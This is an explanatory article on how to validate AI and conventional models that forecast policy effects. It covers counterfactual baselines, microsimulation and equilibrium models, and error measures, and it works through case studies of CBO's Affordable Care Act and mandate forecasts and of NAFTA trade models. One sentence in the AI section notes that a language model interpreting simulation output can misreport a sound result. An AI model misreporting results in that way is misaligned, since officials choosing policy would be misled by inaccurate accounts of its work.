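# Validating AI systems that forecast the effects of government policy

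## What a policy forecast claims and how it can be checked

A policy forecast estimates what a tax, benefit, tariff or regulation will do before it takes effect. Finance ministries, central banks and legislatures depend on these estimates. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of Congress approves, and it gives lawmakers a single figure rather than a range. Economists have long made policy forecasts with purpose-built models. AI systems now make them too, including large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and generate text. An AI system becomes an AI policy adviser when officials use its forecasts to choose between policies. Before they do, they need to validate the system by testing whether its output matches the world well enough for a stated use.

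### Two futures, one of them observed

A policy forecast is harder to check than a weather forecast because it is conditional. It has the form "if the government adopts policy A, outcome Y will follow". Its main claim is usually about the policy effect, which is the difference between spending, employment or prices with the policy and the same quantity without it. The forecast of what happens without the policy is the baseline. Once the government adopts the policy, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. This outcome under the option not taken is called the counterfactual.

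An invented country pays 2.0 million unemployed people 5,000 a year each. A reform would raise the payment to 6,000. The finance ministry expects the number of claimants to stay the same, so it forecasts that the reform will cost an extra 2.0 billion a year. Then unemployment rises, 2.6 million people claim, and the government pays out 15.6 billion in total.

| | Forecast | Outcome if the downturn brought all the extra claimants | Outcome if the reform itself brought 0.2 million of them |
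|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants without the reform | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 2.4 million |
| Claimants with the reform | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Spending without the reform | 10.0 billion | 13.0 billion | 12.0 billion |
| Spending with the reform | 12.0 billion | 15.6 billion | 15.6 billion |
| Policy effect (cost of the reform) | 2.0 billion | 2.6 billion | 3.6 billion |

If the downturn explains all the extra claimants, the reform cost 2.6 billion, or 1,000 per claimant, and the ministry was right about the reform but wrong about unemployment. But perhaps 200,000 people put off taking a job because the benefit had become more generous. Economists call it a behavioural response when people or firms act differently because a policy changed their incentives. In that case the reform cost 3.6 billion and the ministry misjudged the policy as well as the economy, although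 the public accounts would show the same 15.6 billion.

The forecast cost of a law is often hard to check against what the law actually cost. In a primer on uncertainty, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) describes its estimates as "the difference between two uncertain elements". Spending under the 2009 Recovery Act, the American stimulus law, reached $555 billion by 2012, against a forecast of $519 billion. In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections*, Elmendorf (2013), then CBO's director, traced the excess to unemployment insurance, food assistance and tax credits, which a weak recovery had made more expensive. He added that such comparisons are often impossible, because a law's cost may not be recorded separately within a large budget account, and most of the bills CBO analyses never pass. Medicare Part D, the prescription drug programme, was a rare exception. Because it was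 new, its spending was recorded separately, and analysts could compare the forecast of $552 billion through 2013 with a later figure of $358 billion.

### How conventional models produce a number

Microsimulation applies policy rules to a sample of individual people, households or firms and adds up the results. The online textbook chapter *Microsimulation* shows the arithmetic with a made-up tax credit. A family with one child gets $3,000, less 10 cents for every dollar of income above $20,000, so a family with an income of $34,000 gets $1,600. The analyst applies the current and proposed rules to the same families, and the difference between the two totals is the policy effect. Working models are more complex. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, starts from a sample of tax returns and fills the gaps with survey data, according to its *Brief Description of the Tax Model*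 (2026). It then "ages" the sample, scaling up incomes and reweighting the records to match projections for future years, and calculates each household's tax under current law and under the proposal. The Center also makes assumptions about how people respond to tax changes. For the top thousandth of the income distribution, it generally assumes an elasticity of 0.25, meaning that if a tax cut lets these people keep 10 percent more of each extra dollar, their reported income rises by 2.5 percent. The model leaves out changes in working hours that would alter the size of the economy.

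Equilibrium models include those wider effects. The modeller writes equations for how much households buy and work, and how much firms produce and hire, at any given prices and wages. A computer then searches for the prices and wages at which all markets balance. The modeller adds a policy, such as a steel tariff, and the computer searches again. Steel costs more, carmakers buy less of it and hire fewer people, and wages change, which alters demand elsewhere. The policy's estimated effect is the difference between the two solutions. Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, a version that follows the economy over time and includes random shocks. Equilibrium models of all kinds require heavy simplification. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, notes that conventional economic models often replace a varied population with one representative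 household, or assume that everyone forms rational expectations.

### Three ways AI makes a policy forecast

A language model can state a forecast directly, without equations that an official could inspect. British official guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), classes systems of this kind as black box models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models without web access the plans that researchers had registered for economic experiments. For each outcome, the models predicted the treatment effect (the average difference that an intervention makes) and gave a range around it. Their forecasts beat simple benchmarks.

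A language model can also simulate the people a policy affects. Simulated respondents are language models instructed to answer or act as particular people, firms or institutions. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a population of simulated workers, each with a written persona, who respond to tax schedules that another language model proposes. The forecast is the combined result of the workers' choices. Even if the code has no bugs, the forecast can be misleading if simulated workers react to a tax rise differently from real ones.

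A language model can also write and run a conventional model. Korinek (2025), in *AI Agents for Economic Research*, shows economists how to build AI agents that write and debug statistical code, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEconomist*, present a system that turns an economic idea into a runnable simulation. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026), the language model only chooses among policy settings, and an equilibrium model computes the next state of the economy from the current state, the chosen policy and a shock. The forecast is then as credible as the equations, and a policy that raises GDP in such a system has so far been shown to do so only in simulation. The agricultural policy agents that Davis, Jones-Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Co-designing AI agents for agricultural policy* pass simulation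 results back to the language model for interpretation, where it can still misreport a sound result.

### What each check can catch

Verification checks whether the code does what its designers intended. It catches slips such as a monthly income limit applied to annual incomes, but not a wrong assumption coded correctly. One method is to pick a few households with complicated circumstances and follow each through the calculation line by line. AI-written models need verification as much as any others. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested whether two coding agents could reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study. Given the original code, the agents matched every coefficient. Given only the methods section, they reliably reached the same broad conclusions but not the exact figures, so several different programs can fit the same written description of a model.

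Modellers also compare a model with past data, usually after adjusting its parameters to fit that data as closely as possible. A poor fit shows that the model fails to reproduce even events its builders knew about. A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten years of unemployment figures and still be badly wrong about the eleventh.

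A held-out test catches that failure. The tester withholds some results while developers build or train the model, then compares its predictions with those results. Leakage, where the model has seen the answers before the test, is hard to prevent with language models because their training text may contain the results. To guard against it, Vivalt scored each model only on papers with results released after its training data ended.

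A model can pass a held-out test and still fail under conditions unlike those it was tested on. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), an American expert report on models in science and engineering, illustrates this with falling balls. Researchers time a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball over drops of up to 60 metres, use the timings to set a model's parameters, and then try to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. They have no timings for softballs or for any drop above 60 metres, and the report treats how much allowance to make for such an extrapolation as an open research question. Policy forecasters can face the same problem. In RAND's *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026), economist Jeffrey Wenger points out that corporate tax rates have changed many times, so analysts have seen how firms react, but the shift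 in spending during the COVID-19 pandemic had no precedent, so forecasters had to fall back on theory.

Ex-post evaluation compares a forecast with what happened after the policy took effect. It is the only one of these checks that exposes a forecast to events its makers didn't foresee, such as a recession or the 2012 Supreme Court ruling that let US states opt out of expanding Medicaid. The procedure is fairly mechanical for a baseline. CBO (2026) removes the estimated effects of laws passed after its projection and compares the rest with the actual budget. But a US National Research Council panel found in *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991) that conditional estimates of policy effects are harder to compare with reality than ordinary economic forecasts are.

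An evaluator checking a forecast of a policy's effect needs an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tested forecasts of how rule changes would affect the crowdsourced fact-checking notes on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. A statistical model, fitted to data from before each change, estimated the activity that would have followed without it. Forecasters had to say whether actual activity would be more than 20 percent above that estimate, more than 20 percent below it, or in between. A forecaster could therefore lose a point because the statistical model was wrong. A randomised experiment gives a more reliable estimate because chance decides who gets the policy, so the outcomes of people who don't get it show roughly what would have happened to those who did.

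Even with good data, a forecast can be harder to check if publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. Such a forecast is called performative. For example, if a ministry predicts that a home insulation grant will run out by June, householders may rush to apply in March and help to empty the fund. The forecast would then be accurate partly because householders acted on it.

### Measuring the error

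Suppose two models each forecast the costs of four policies, and the true costs later become known. Model A's errors are +1, −1, +1 and −1 billion. Model B forecasts three of the costs exactly and overestimates the fourth by 3 billion.

The average of A's errors is zero. CBO warns in a review of its economic forecasts that a small mean error can come from large misses that cancel. Mean absolute error ignores the signs and is 1 for A and 0.75 for B. Mean squared error squares each miss before averaging and is 1 for A and 2.25 for B, so B is better on the first measure but worse on the second. Which measure to use depends on whether a single miss of 3 billion does more damage than four misses of 1 billion.

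When the "true" effect comes from an experiment, part of a forecast's measured error is due to chance in the experiment's sampling. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the squared standard error from the forecast's squared error. The standard error measures how far the experiment's result would typically stray by chance. If a forecast misses the measured effect by 0.3, its squared error is 0.09. With a standard error of 0.2, chance accounts for 0.04 of that on average, which leaves 0.05 for the forecast.

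Measuring how much a forecasting method contributes also requires comparing its error with that of a simpler method. According to data in the National Research Council's 2012 report, the high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma, was within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast on 90 percent of days. A forecast that simply repeated today's temperature for tomorrow was within 14°F equally often.

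Calibration means that a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often it is right. (Economists also use the word for setting a model's parameters.) If a model gives an 80 percent range for each of ten policies, about eight of the outcomes should fall inside their ranges. If only five do, the model is overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Someone who answers "50 percent" to every question, in a set where half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't show which events are more likely than others.

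### Good enough for what

The National Research Council's 2012 report defines validation as checking whether a model's error falls within a tolerance set by the model's intended use. The same forecasts can therefore be valid for one purpose but not another.

Suppose three versions of a benefit would cost 2, 3 and 4 billion, and a model forecasts 3, 4 and 5 billion. A minister who wants the cheapest version can pick it correctly from these forecasts, but a treasury that budgets from them will set aside 1 billion too much whichever version it picks. Ranking options is often easier than forecasting their levels, because an error that affects every option equally cancels out when they are compared. For this reason, the 1991 panel advised users to treat a microsimulation's estimates of levels as less certain than its estimates of differences. Ranking loses this advantage when the options are close.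 If two schemes would cost 2.0 and 2.1 billion, errors of just 0.1 billion can reverse their order, although the wrong choice would then cost only 0.1 billion more.

A forecast used to choose whom a policy should target must be accurate about how the effect differs between groups. Suppose a training scheme, open to equal numbers of people under 25 and over 50, raises employment by 10 percentage points in the younger group and has no effect in the older one. A model that forecasts 5 points for both groups gets the average right, but an official using it to allocate places would have no reason to favour the younger group and could spend half the budget on people the scheme does not help.

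## Comparing microsimulation forecasts with what happened

American agencies had relied on microsimulation for more than twenty years when the National Research Council panel reviewed it in 1991. By then, modellers had built at least six major models and between ten and twenty minor ones. The panel searched for studies that tested any of these models and found 13. Nine of the studies compared a model's output with actual figures, and only one of the nine clearly did so more than once.

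The panel attributed this more to the size of the job than to carelessness. The models were large and complicated, and they forecast what would happen if a particular bill passed. Congress rarely passes exactly the version that analysts simulated, so there is often no outcome to compare with the forecast. An evaluator can instead run an old dataset through the model under the rules that Congress did adopt, or run today's model on the rules of a past year to see whether it reproduces that year's figures. Either check takes weeks, and agency staff were already under pressure to produce estimates for pending bills.

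### When analysts agree with each other

Agencies mostly settled for a weaker check, which the panel calls corroboration. Analysts asked whether a result looked plausible, or compared it with a rough calculation or another agency's model. This caught mistakes. In the late 1980s, Congress was considering a rule that every state must pay welfare to two-parent families with an unemployed parent. TRIM2, a microsimulation model of American welfare programmes, projected that the ordinary welfare caseload would also rise in states that had not previously covered such families. CBO's model showed no comparable rise. Analysts traced the difference to TRIM2's treatment of take-up, the share of entitled people who claim. Its designers had treated having an unemployed-parent programme as a sign that a state was generous, and the model raised take-up among all families in generous states. It therefore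 raised take-up in states that would have the programme only because Congress required it, though the requirement would not have made them more generous.

Comparing models with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. For years the main models put take-up of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main American cash benefit for poor families, at over 90 percent, and analysts concluded that nearly every entitled family was already claiming. After 1980 the simulated rate dropped to about 80 percent, although families had not changed their behaviour. The Census Bureau had made a seemingly minor change to how its survey coded family relationships, which allowed the models to identify about 1 million more entitled families living inside larger households. These families claimed less often than others, so the earlier estimates had all been too high.

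An error of that size matters most for reforms that encourage people to claim. Suppose 3.6 million families receive a benefit. If take-up is 90 percent, 4.0 million families are entitled, and a simpler application form can add at most 400,000 claimants. If take-up is 80 percent, 4.5 million are entitled, and the form could add up to 900,000.

### What the early tests found

In 1989, Doyle and Trippe tested the MATH model by using it to simulate the food stamp programme, which helped poor households buy food, for August 1984. They used survey data for that year, so errors in economic forecasting could not affect the result. According to the National Research Council, MATH came close to the actual total costs, caseloads, and distribution of household sizes and incomes. But it produced too few recipient households with school-age children that also received public assistance, and too many with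 elderly members and earnings. Doyle and Trippe suspected the survey data and switched to a different survey, but the errors remained.

They also tested ageing by adjusting a 1980 sample to represent 1984 and comparing it with the real 1984 sample. Ageing made the sample more accurate on the characteristics that the modellers had matched to 1984 totals. On others, such as household income relative to the poverty line, it left accuracy unchanged or made it slightly worse. An aged sample can therefore match every official total its makers chose and still misplace the households near a benefit's income limit.

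In 1988 Kormendi and Meguire used TRIM2 to simulate changes in welfare between 1979 and 1985, a period that included large cuts in 1981. The simulation's errors generally ran from 1 to 6 percent for the benefits paid but 5 to 30 percent for the number of recipient units. Kormendi and Meguire also tested the forecasts state by state, and the National Research Council reports that the forecasts for the number of units had essentially no correlation with the survey figures. Some of that may be noise, because a national survey reaches few welfare families in a small state, but an official could not have used those forecasts to decide where to send more caseworkers.

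Two models of retirement income disagreed so much that a problem was clear before the outcome was known. For men aged 65 in 2000, DYNASIM projected an average private pension of $3,509 and PRISM projected $6,160. Haveman and Lacker, who compared the two in 1984, could list likely reasons for the difference but could not say which model was more credible. They described both as "effectively, black boxes", a label that British guidance now applies to language models. An official could read every equation in DYNASIM and still not know why it projected $3,509.

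The National Academies panel's literature review, *Evaluations of Microsimulation Models*, found only one model, TATSIM, whose developers had tried to estimate a margin of error for its results. TATSIM predicted how much people would work under a reformed welfare system. Its margins were tiny compared with the actual discrepancies in predictions of work. They covered chance error in a few estimated quantities but not the possibility that the model misrepresented people's behaviour.

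### Sixteen versions of one model

The panel then ran its own test with the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Starting from survey data for 1983, the researchers used TRIM2 to simulate AFDC in 1987 under the law of 1987. They varied three parts of the model where a competent modeller could have chosen differently:

- They either corrected for people the survey tends to miss or left the sample alone.
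- AFDC counted income by the month but the survey recorded it by the year, so they spread earnings over the year with either a detailed method or a cruder one.
- They either left the 1983 sample as it was or aged it in one of three ways, matching it to the 1987 population, then also to unemployment, then also to incomes.

Two times two times four gives 16 versions. For the truth the researchers used the government's quality-control records of actual AFDC cases.

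| Change from 1983 to 1987 | Actual | Lowest of 16 versions | Highest of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFDC participants | +98,000 | −213,000 | +293,000 |
| Total benefits paid | +$2.5 billion | +$1.6 billion | +$3.7 billion |
| Share of adults with no earnings (percentage points) | −2.3 | −0.9 | +1.7 |

The 16 versions differed even on whether the caseload would rise or fall, and none came close to the actual change for adults without earnings. The undercount correction and the choice of ageing method affected the results most, while the method for spreading earnings over the year had much less effect. A version that did well on family size might do badly on income, so the researchers could not have identified a best version overall, either in advance or after seeing the results.

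A forecast that left the 1983 figures unchanged would have missed the number of participants by 98,000. The lowest TRIM2 forecast missed it by 311,000 and the highest by 195,000. The no-change forecast beat many versions of TRIM2 on total participants and some other aggregates, but it was much worse at describing the make-up of the caseload, which is the main reason for simulating individual households.

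These results probably overstate the model's accuracy in one respect. The researchers aged the sample with real population, unemployment and income figures, which an analyst working in 1983 would have had to forecast. In other respects the test was harsh. Unemployment fell from 8 to 5 percent over the period, a difficult change to handle with a model built to calculate benefits. The quality-control records also came from a sample and contained errors.

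A bigger limitation is that welfare law hardly changed between 1983 and 1987. The experiment therefore tested how well TRIM2 could project the caseload through an economic recovery, and it gave little information about forecasts of reform. The panel also wanted to simulate a large reform, such as a national minimum benefit, to learn whether the estimated difference between two policies varies less across versions of the model than the estimated level under either policy. It ran out of time and money, according to the National Academies account of the experiment. The panel's advice to trust differences more than levels therefore rested on a sensible argument that errors cancel, which the panel had not tested.

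Unexpectedly, the experiment's simulations of 1987 were sometimes more accurate with the 1983 survey than with the 1987 one. When the researchers investigated, they found eight states where the later survey contained too few entitled families to account for the people known to be receiving AFDC. In Michigan, the number of entitled families had dropped by 22 percent in one year, which the researchers never fully explained.

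This work took about 1,400 hours of staff time and $60,000, mostly because the modellers had not designed TRIM2 so that its parts could be swapped. Computing is far cheaper now and AI agents can write the alternative modules, so an agency has less excuse for publishing results from only one version. An AI system that builds a microsimulation on request will make many such choices, and its user needs to see how much the answer changes when the system makes them differently.

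### The working lives of 12,000 Germans

Most tests compare a model's totals with official totals, but one German study compared projections for individuals with what happened to them. The AVID model used survey answers and administrative records on about 12,000 Germans to project their careers and their incomes in old age. Seven years later, researchers surveyed the original respondents again. *Spot On or Way Off?* (Frommert 2015) compared the simulated employment histories with the real ones.

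AVID's totals matched the actual figures very well, both for the population at a given date and for the amounts that individuals built up over time. But its simulated people moved in and out of work too often, while real people stayed in the same situation for longer. This led AVID to understate inequality. Frommert traces the excess movement to the period from which the modellers had estimated the model's parameters.

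An extreme, invented case shows how that can happen. Over ten years, one person always has a job and another never does. A model that makes them swap places every year gets the employment rate right every year, at 50 percent. But it gives each of them five years of pension contributions, when one should have ten and the other none. AVID's error was milder, since its accumulated totals were close. Still, a model that passed every check on its averages could have misled a ministry about how many pensioners would be poor.

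### Forecasting the Affordable Care Act

The tests so far mostly checked whether a model could reproduce a known year. Officials published forecasts for the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a major reform, before it took effect, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened. The law extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. It set up marketplaces where people without insurance from an employer could buy their own, often with a federal subsidy. It also required most residents to have insurance or pay a penalty, a rule known as the individual mandate.

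The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation forecast the effects of the Affordable Care Act using a microsimulation model, several other models and a good deal of judgement. They published estimates in March 2010 and revised them in later years. The main expansions of insurance coverage began in 2014. CBO later compared its 2010 and 2013 forecasts with the results, and *The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman, 2015) independently checked the forecasts for the first year.

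| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people under 65 with insurance, 2016 | 92% (made in 2010), 89% (made in 2013) | 90% |
| Marketplace enrolment, 2014 | 30% too high | |
| Medicaid enrolment, 2014 | About 14% too low | |
| Marketplace costs, 2014 | 28% too high | |
| Federal subsidies, 2014 and 2015 combined | 14% too high (made in 2010), 14% too low (made in 2013) | |
| Federal subsidies, 2016 | 43% too high (made in 2010), 29% too high (made in 2013) | |

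The federal subsidies in the last two rows include Medicaid spending on newly eligible people as well as help with marketplace premiums.

The coverage forecast looks better or worse depending on how its error is stated. CBO first forecast that 92 percent of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016, and 90 percent did, an error of two percentage points. But that forecast also put the uninsured share at 8 percent when it was actually 10, which is too low by a fifth. A fairer test is to compare the forecast with an assumption of no change. In 2013, the year before the expansions, 83 percent had insurance, so assuming no change would have given an error of seven points for 2016, compared with two for CBO's first forecast and one for its second.

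The projections were least accurate for the marketplaces, where the error grew over time. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, put 2016 enrolment at 12 million, against a projection of 21 million. CBO found that the government's Medicare and Medicaid actuaries, RAND and the consultancy Lewin had generally overestimated health subsidies for all three years. It also found that their average for 2016 was about as far off as its own, so agreement between forecasters was again poor evidence that they were right.

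### Where the errors came from

CBO's forecast of marketplace enrolment in 2014 missed by 30 percent, partly because it mispredicted incomes and health care prices. Glied and colleagues calculated that if CBO had predicted both correctly, its forecast would have been within 18 percent of the outcome. An evaluator should therefore rerun a model with actual incomes and prices before attributing the error to its assumptions about behaviour.

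Another part of the error came from a court ruling. CBO's first forecast assumed that every state would expand Medicaid, as the law required. After the Supreme Court made expansion optional in 2012, 19 states chose not to expand, according to PolitiFact. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, estimated that after adjusting for those states, the uninsured rate fell almost 90 percent as much as CBO had predicted in 2010. That adjustment is reasonable, but it is also an estimate of what would have happened if every state had taken part.

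A fact check on the website of WBIR, an American television station, avoided the problem by judging CBO mainly on the forecasts it revised after the ruling. These put the uninsured rate among people under 65 at 11 percent in 2016, against an actual 10.3 percent. But this approach leaves out the forecast that Congress had when it voted.

The ruling should have raised marketplace enrolment, because people with incomes just above the poverty line in states that refused to expand Medicaid could get subsidised marketplace insurance instead. It therefore doesn't explain why the marketplace forecast was too high. Implementation may have lowered enrolment. Ben Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, told PolitiFact that CBO could hardly have foreseen how persistently hostile Republican politicians would be to the law, and that their hostility had undoubtedly held enrolment back.

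CBO attributes its errors in projecting subsidy costs mainly to the economy and to how people and employers responded to the law, and less to court decisions, new legislation and administrative action. No model can predict the last three. But a health insurance model is meant to predict how people and employers respond, so errors there count against the model.

### How the parts cancelled

CBO came close on the total number of people with insurance partly because it overestimated marketplace enrolment and underestimated Medicaid enrolment. Suppose 10 million people had joined each programme. At the error rates Glied and colleagues found for 2014, CBO would have forecast 13 million for the marketplaces and 8.6 million for Medicaid. The total forecast would have been 21.6 million against an outcome of 20 million, an error of 8 percent, compared with 30 percent for the marketplaces and 14 percent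 for Medicaid.

Employers can produce the same effect. Over half of Americans under 65 have insurance through work. If a forecaster expects a firm to drop its health plan and the firm keeps it, the forecast of marketplace enrollment is too high, but the forecast of total coverage is still right because the workers are insured.

Errors that cancel out in a forecast of how many people will have insurance may not cancel out in a forecast of spending, because a worker who stays on an employer's plan, for example, needs no marketplace subsidy. This helps explain how the 2010 forecast for 2016 could be off by two percentage points on coverage and by 43 percent on federal subsidies. It gave legislators a useful estimate of how many people would have insurance but a poor estimate of the effect on the budget. The coverage errors also cancelled out partly by luck, and under another law, or the same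 law in another decade, both might go in the same direction.

Some of the law's effects have never been checked. CBO had forecast that the law as a whole would reduce the deficit, but it says that nobody can now isolate that effect in the data. Even the "actual" figures can contain a forecast. When CBO compared its forecast with the others, it had to count people who had already been eligible for Medicaid but signed up only after the law drew their attention to it. Administrative records do not show which of them would have enrolled anyway, so CBO used its own estimate, which made up 10 percent of the "actual" figure for 2016.

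### The shrinking effect of the mandate

The individual mandate is the clearest example of a policy whose effect could not be determined from the published totals. CBO repeatedly estimated how many more people would be uninsured if Congress removed the mandate or its penalty.

| Date of CBO's estimate | Extra people without insurance | Year the estimate refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 million | 2019 |
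| December 2016 | 16 million | 2026 |
| November 2017 | 13 million | 2027 |
| May 2018 | 8.5 million | 2027 |
| May 2019 | 7 million | 2021, then roughly constant |

CBO cut its estimate of the coverage loss from 16 to 13 million people because it had updated its projections of insurance coverage and now assumed that people and employers would react more slowly. CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate*, which published the 13 million figure, warned that CBO was revising its methods and that the revision would probably make the effect smaller still. CBO didn't wait for the revision because Congress was debating the mandate. Congress then ended the penalty, starting in 2019. In May 2018 the estimate fell to 8.5 million, as HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won’t be as bad for insurance coverage* reported, and a year later a new version of the simulation model lowered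 it to 7 million.

Much of the uncertainty concerned what CBO called nonfinancial effects. CBO assumed that the mandate encouraged people to buy insurance more strongly than the financial incentive of a few-hundred-dollar penalty would alone, because people tend to obey the law and react more to a penalty than to a subsidy. Other organisations gave these effects less weight and produced smaller estimates. CBO said the available evidence was limited.

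The estimates from 2010 to May 2018 all came before the penalty ended, so none of the revisions was based on the observed effects of repeal. The later count of uninsured people would not have shown those effects on its own either. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, pointed out that in CBO's 2018 projections the loss of the mandate lowered enrolment by an average of 8 million a year, but the projected number of uninsured people rose by only 3 million in 2019 and 5 million by 2027. Economic factors and new rules on cheaper insurance plans offset the rest.

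A forecast can also get the total right and the policy's effect wrong. In 2010 CBO expected 23 million people under 65 to be uninsured in 2019 with the mandate and 39 million without it, a difference of 16 million. Suppose that 31 million people would in fact have been uninsured without the mandate, and that its true effect was 8 million, which still leaves 23 million uninsured. If the law had stayed unchanged, an evaluator who counted 23 million uninsured people in 2019 would have judged the forecast perfect, although its estimate of the policy's effect was twice the true one. Comparing a forecast with an outcome measures the net error, after offsetting errors cancel, and the error in the policy effect can be larger or smaller than that.

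To estimate the mandate's effect, a researcher needs people who faced the mandate but not the law's other incentives. In *How Did the ACA's Individual Mandate Affect Insurance Coverage?*, Fiedler studied people who were subject to the penalty but earned too much to qualify for marketplace subsidies, so the subsidies are less likely to explain a rise in their coverage. He found that the mandate had increased coverage substantially, which counts against the claim by the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress that it had done little or nothing. People with lower incomes, who made up most of those the law was meant to reach, may have responded differently.

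## Comparing equilibrium-model forecasts with what happened

Congress removed the mandate penalty for the whole country at once, so evaluators had little more than a national total to check forecasts against. They can check tariff forecasts in more detail, because a government sets separate rates on thousands of products and an equilibrium model predicts how trade and prices will change across many industries. Economists who have compared such predictions with later trade figures disagree about how well the models did, partly because they measure accuracy in different ways.

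### From a tariff cut to a trade forecast

Before a trade model is used to forecast, it must reproduce the data for a real year. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) describes the usual procedure. Modellers start with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and add data on trade and tariffs. They treat German and Japanese cars as different products, an approach called the Armington assumption after the economist who proposed it in 1969. Without this assumption, everyone in a simple model would buy cars from whichever country sold them most cheaply, whereas real countries both import and export cars. The modellers then set buyers' preferences so that the model's solution matches the spending recorded in the chosen year.

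Next, suppose the modelers drop the US tariff on Mexican cloth. American buyers pay less for it and switch some of their spending to it from American and Asian cloth. Mexican mills buy more cotton and hire more workers, which pushes up Mexican wages and offsets part of the price cut. American mills shrink, and their workers look for other jobs. The forecast is the change in trade once all these markets balance again.

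How much buyers switch between countries' goods when relative prices change depends on a number called the Armington elasticity. If it is 3 and Mexican cloth becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to American cloth, the ratio of Mexican to American cloth purchased rises by about 3 percent. Modellers cannot estimate this number from one year's figures, because those figures cover purchases at only one set of prices. They need other evidence, and their estimates vary with the method.

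Suppose a country buys 10 imported shirts for every 100 domestic ones and then removes a 10 percent tariff. If wages don't change, the ratio of imported to domestic shirts rises by a factor of 1.1 raised to the power of the elasticity. An elasticity of 3 gives a factor of 1.33, or about 13 imported shirts for every 100 domestic ones, while an elasticity of 8 gives a factor of 2.14, or about 21 imported shirts.

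The choice of elasticity matters just as much in a full model. In *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015) loaded GTAP, a model that governments use widely, with data from before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). They then removed the barriers between the United States, Canada and Mexico, once with every elasticity set to 3 and once with every elasticity at 8.

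| Change in Mexico's share of US imports | Forecast, elasticity 3 | Forecast, elasticity 8 | Actual, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles | +70% | +292% | +292% |
| Machinery | +36% | +128% | +141% |
| Food | +46% | +168% | +82% |
| Chemicals | +36% | +131% | +46% |
| Paper | +15% | +51% | −1% |

With an elasticity of 8, the model predicts the growth in textiles exactly, while an elasticity of 3 predicts only a quarter of it. For food and chemicals, an elasticity of 8 predicts more than twice the actual change, and 3 comes closer. A modeller who could choose a separate elasticity for each industry after seeing the outcome could match the results for most of them.

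The elasticity has much less influence on which industries the model predicts will grow most. Across 32 trade flows, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.83 with elasticities of 3 and 0.90 with elasticities of 8. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Halving every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, so a model can rank industries well and still forecast far too little growth.

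### What the NAFTA models predicted

Before NAFTA took effect in 1994, economists mainly used equilibrium models to tell policymakers what it would do. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) evaluated three of the most prominent. All three drastically underestimated the growth in trade and missed much of the variation between industries. The forecasts below come from one of the three, by Brown, Deardorff and Stern, and the actual figures come from Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*.

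| Change relative to the country's GDP | Forecast | Actual, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | +4% | +67% |
| Canadian imports | +4% | +58% |
| Mexican exports | +51% | +120% |
| Mexican imports | +34% | +64% |
| US exports | +3% | +39% |
| US imports | +2% | +46% |

The model correctly predicted that exports and imports would grow most in Mexico, but its forecasts for Canada and the United States were less than a tenth of the actual change. Part of that gap arose because Brown, Deardorff and Stern simulated only NAFTA, while trade over those 19 years also grew for other reasons. For example, Mexico had begun lowering its trade barriers before the agreement.

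General growth in trade does less to explain why a model ranked industries in the wrong order. In *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe compared the predictions of another of the three models, Sobarzo's, with the growth of Mexico's imports from its two partners between 1989 and 2009, relative to Mexican GDP. The model predicted that tobacco imports would fall by 12 percent, but they rose by 576 percent. It predicted a 3 percent fall for chemicals, which rose by 219 percent. It predicted one of the larger increases for wood, which grew by only 3 percent. The correlation between predicted and actual changes across 21 industries, weighted by their importance, was −0.12. An official who had used the model to decide which Mexican industries needed help against imports would have done no better than by choosing at random. Kehoe put the average correlation at about zero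 for the models presented at a 1992 conference on NAFTA.

### Why trade grew more than the models allowed

Shikher traced part of the shortfall to the elasticity. Shikher's later model follows Eaton and Kortum, who explained trade by differences in productivity between producers in the same industry. Its counterpart to the Armington elasticity is 8.28, while Brown, Deardorff and Stern used about 3. Excluding trade between Canada and Mexico, the model's predicted changes in import shares averaged 43 percent, compared with an actual average of 36 percent. When Shikher lowered the elasticity to 3, the average predicted change fell to 10 percent, almost the same as in the older model.

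Non-tariff barriers, such as quotas and licensing rules, account for more of the older model's poor ranking of industries than its low elasticity does. With the elasticity set to 3, Shikher's model still had a correlation of 0.87 with the outcome, compared with 0.31 for Brown, Deardorff and Stern. Modellers have to convert each non-tariff barrier into an equivalent tariff before they can remove it, and the conversion is difficult. In a version of Shikher's model that already used the older model's tariffs, adding the older model's estimates of non-tariff barriers cut the correlation from 0.88 to 0.74.

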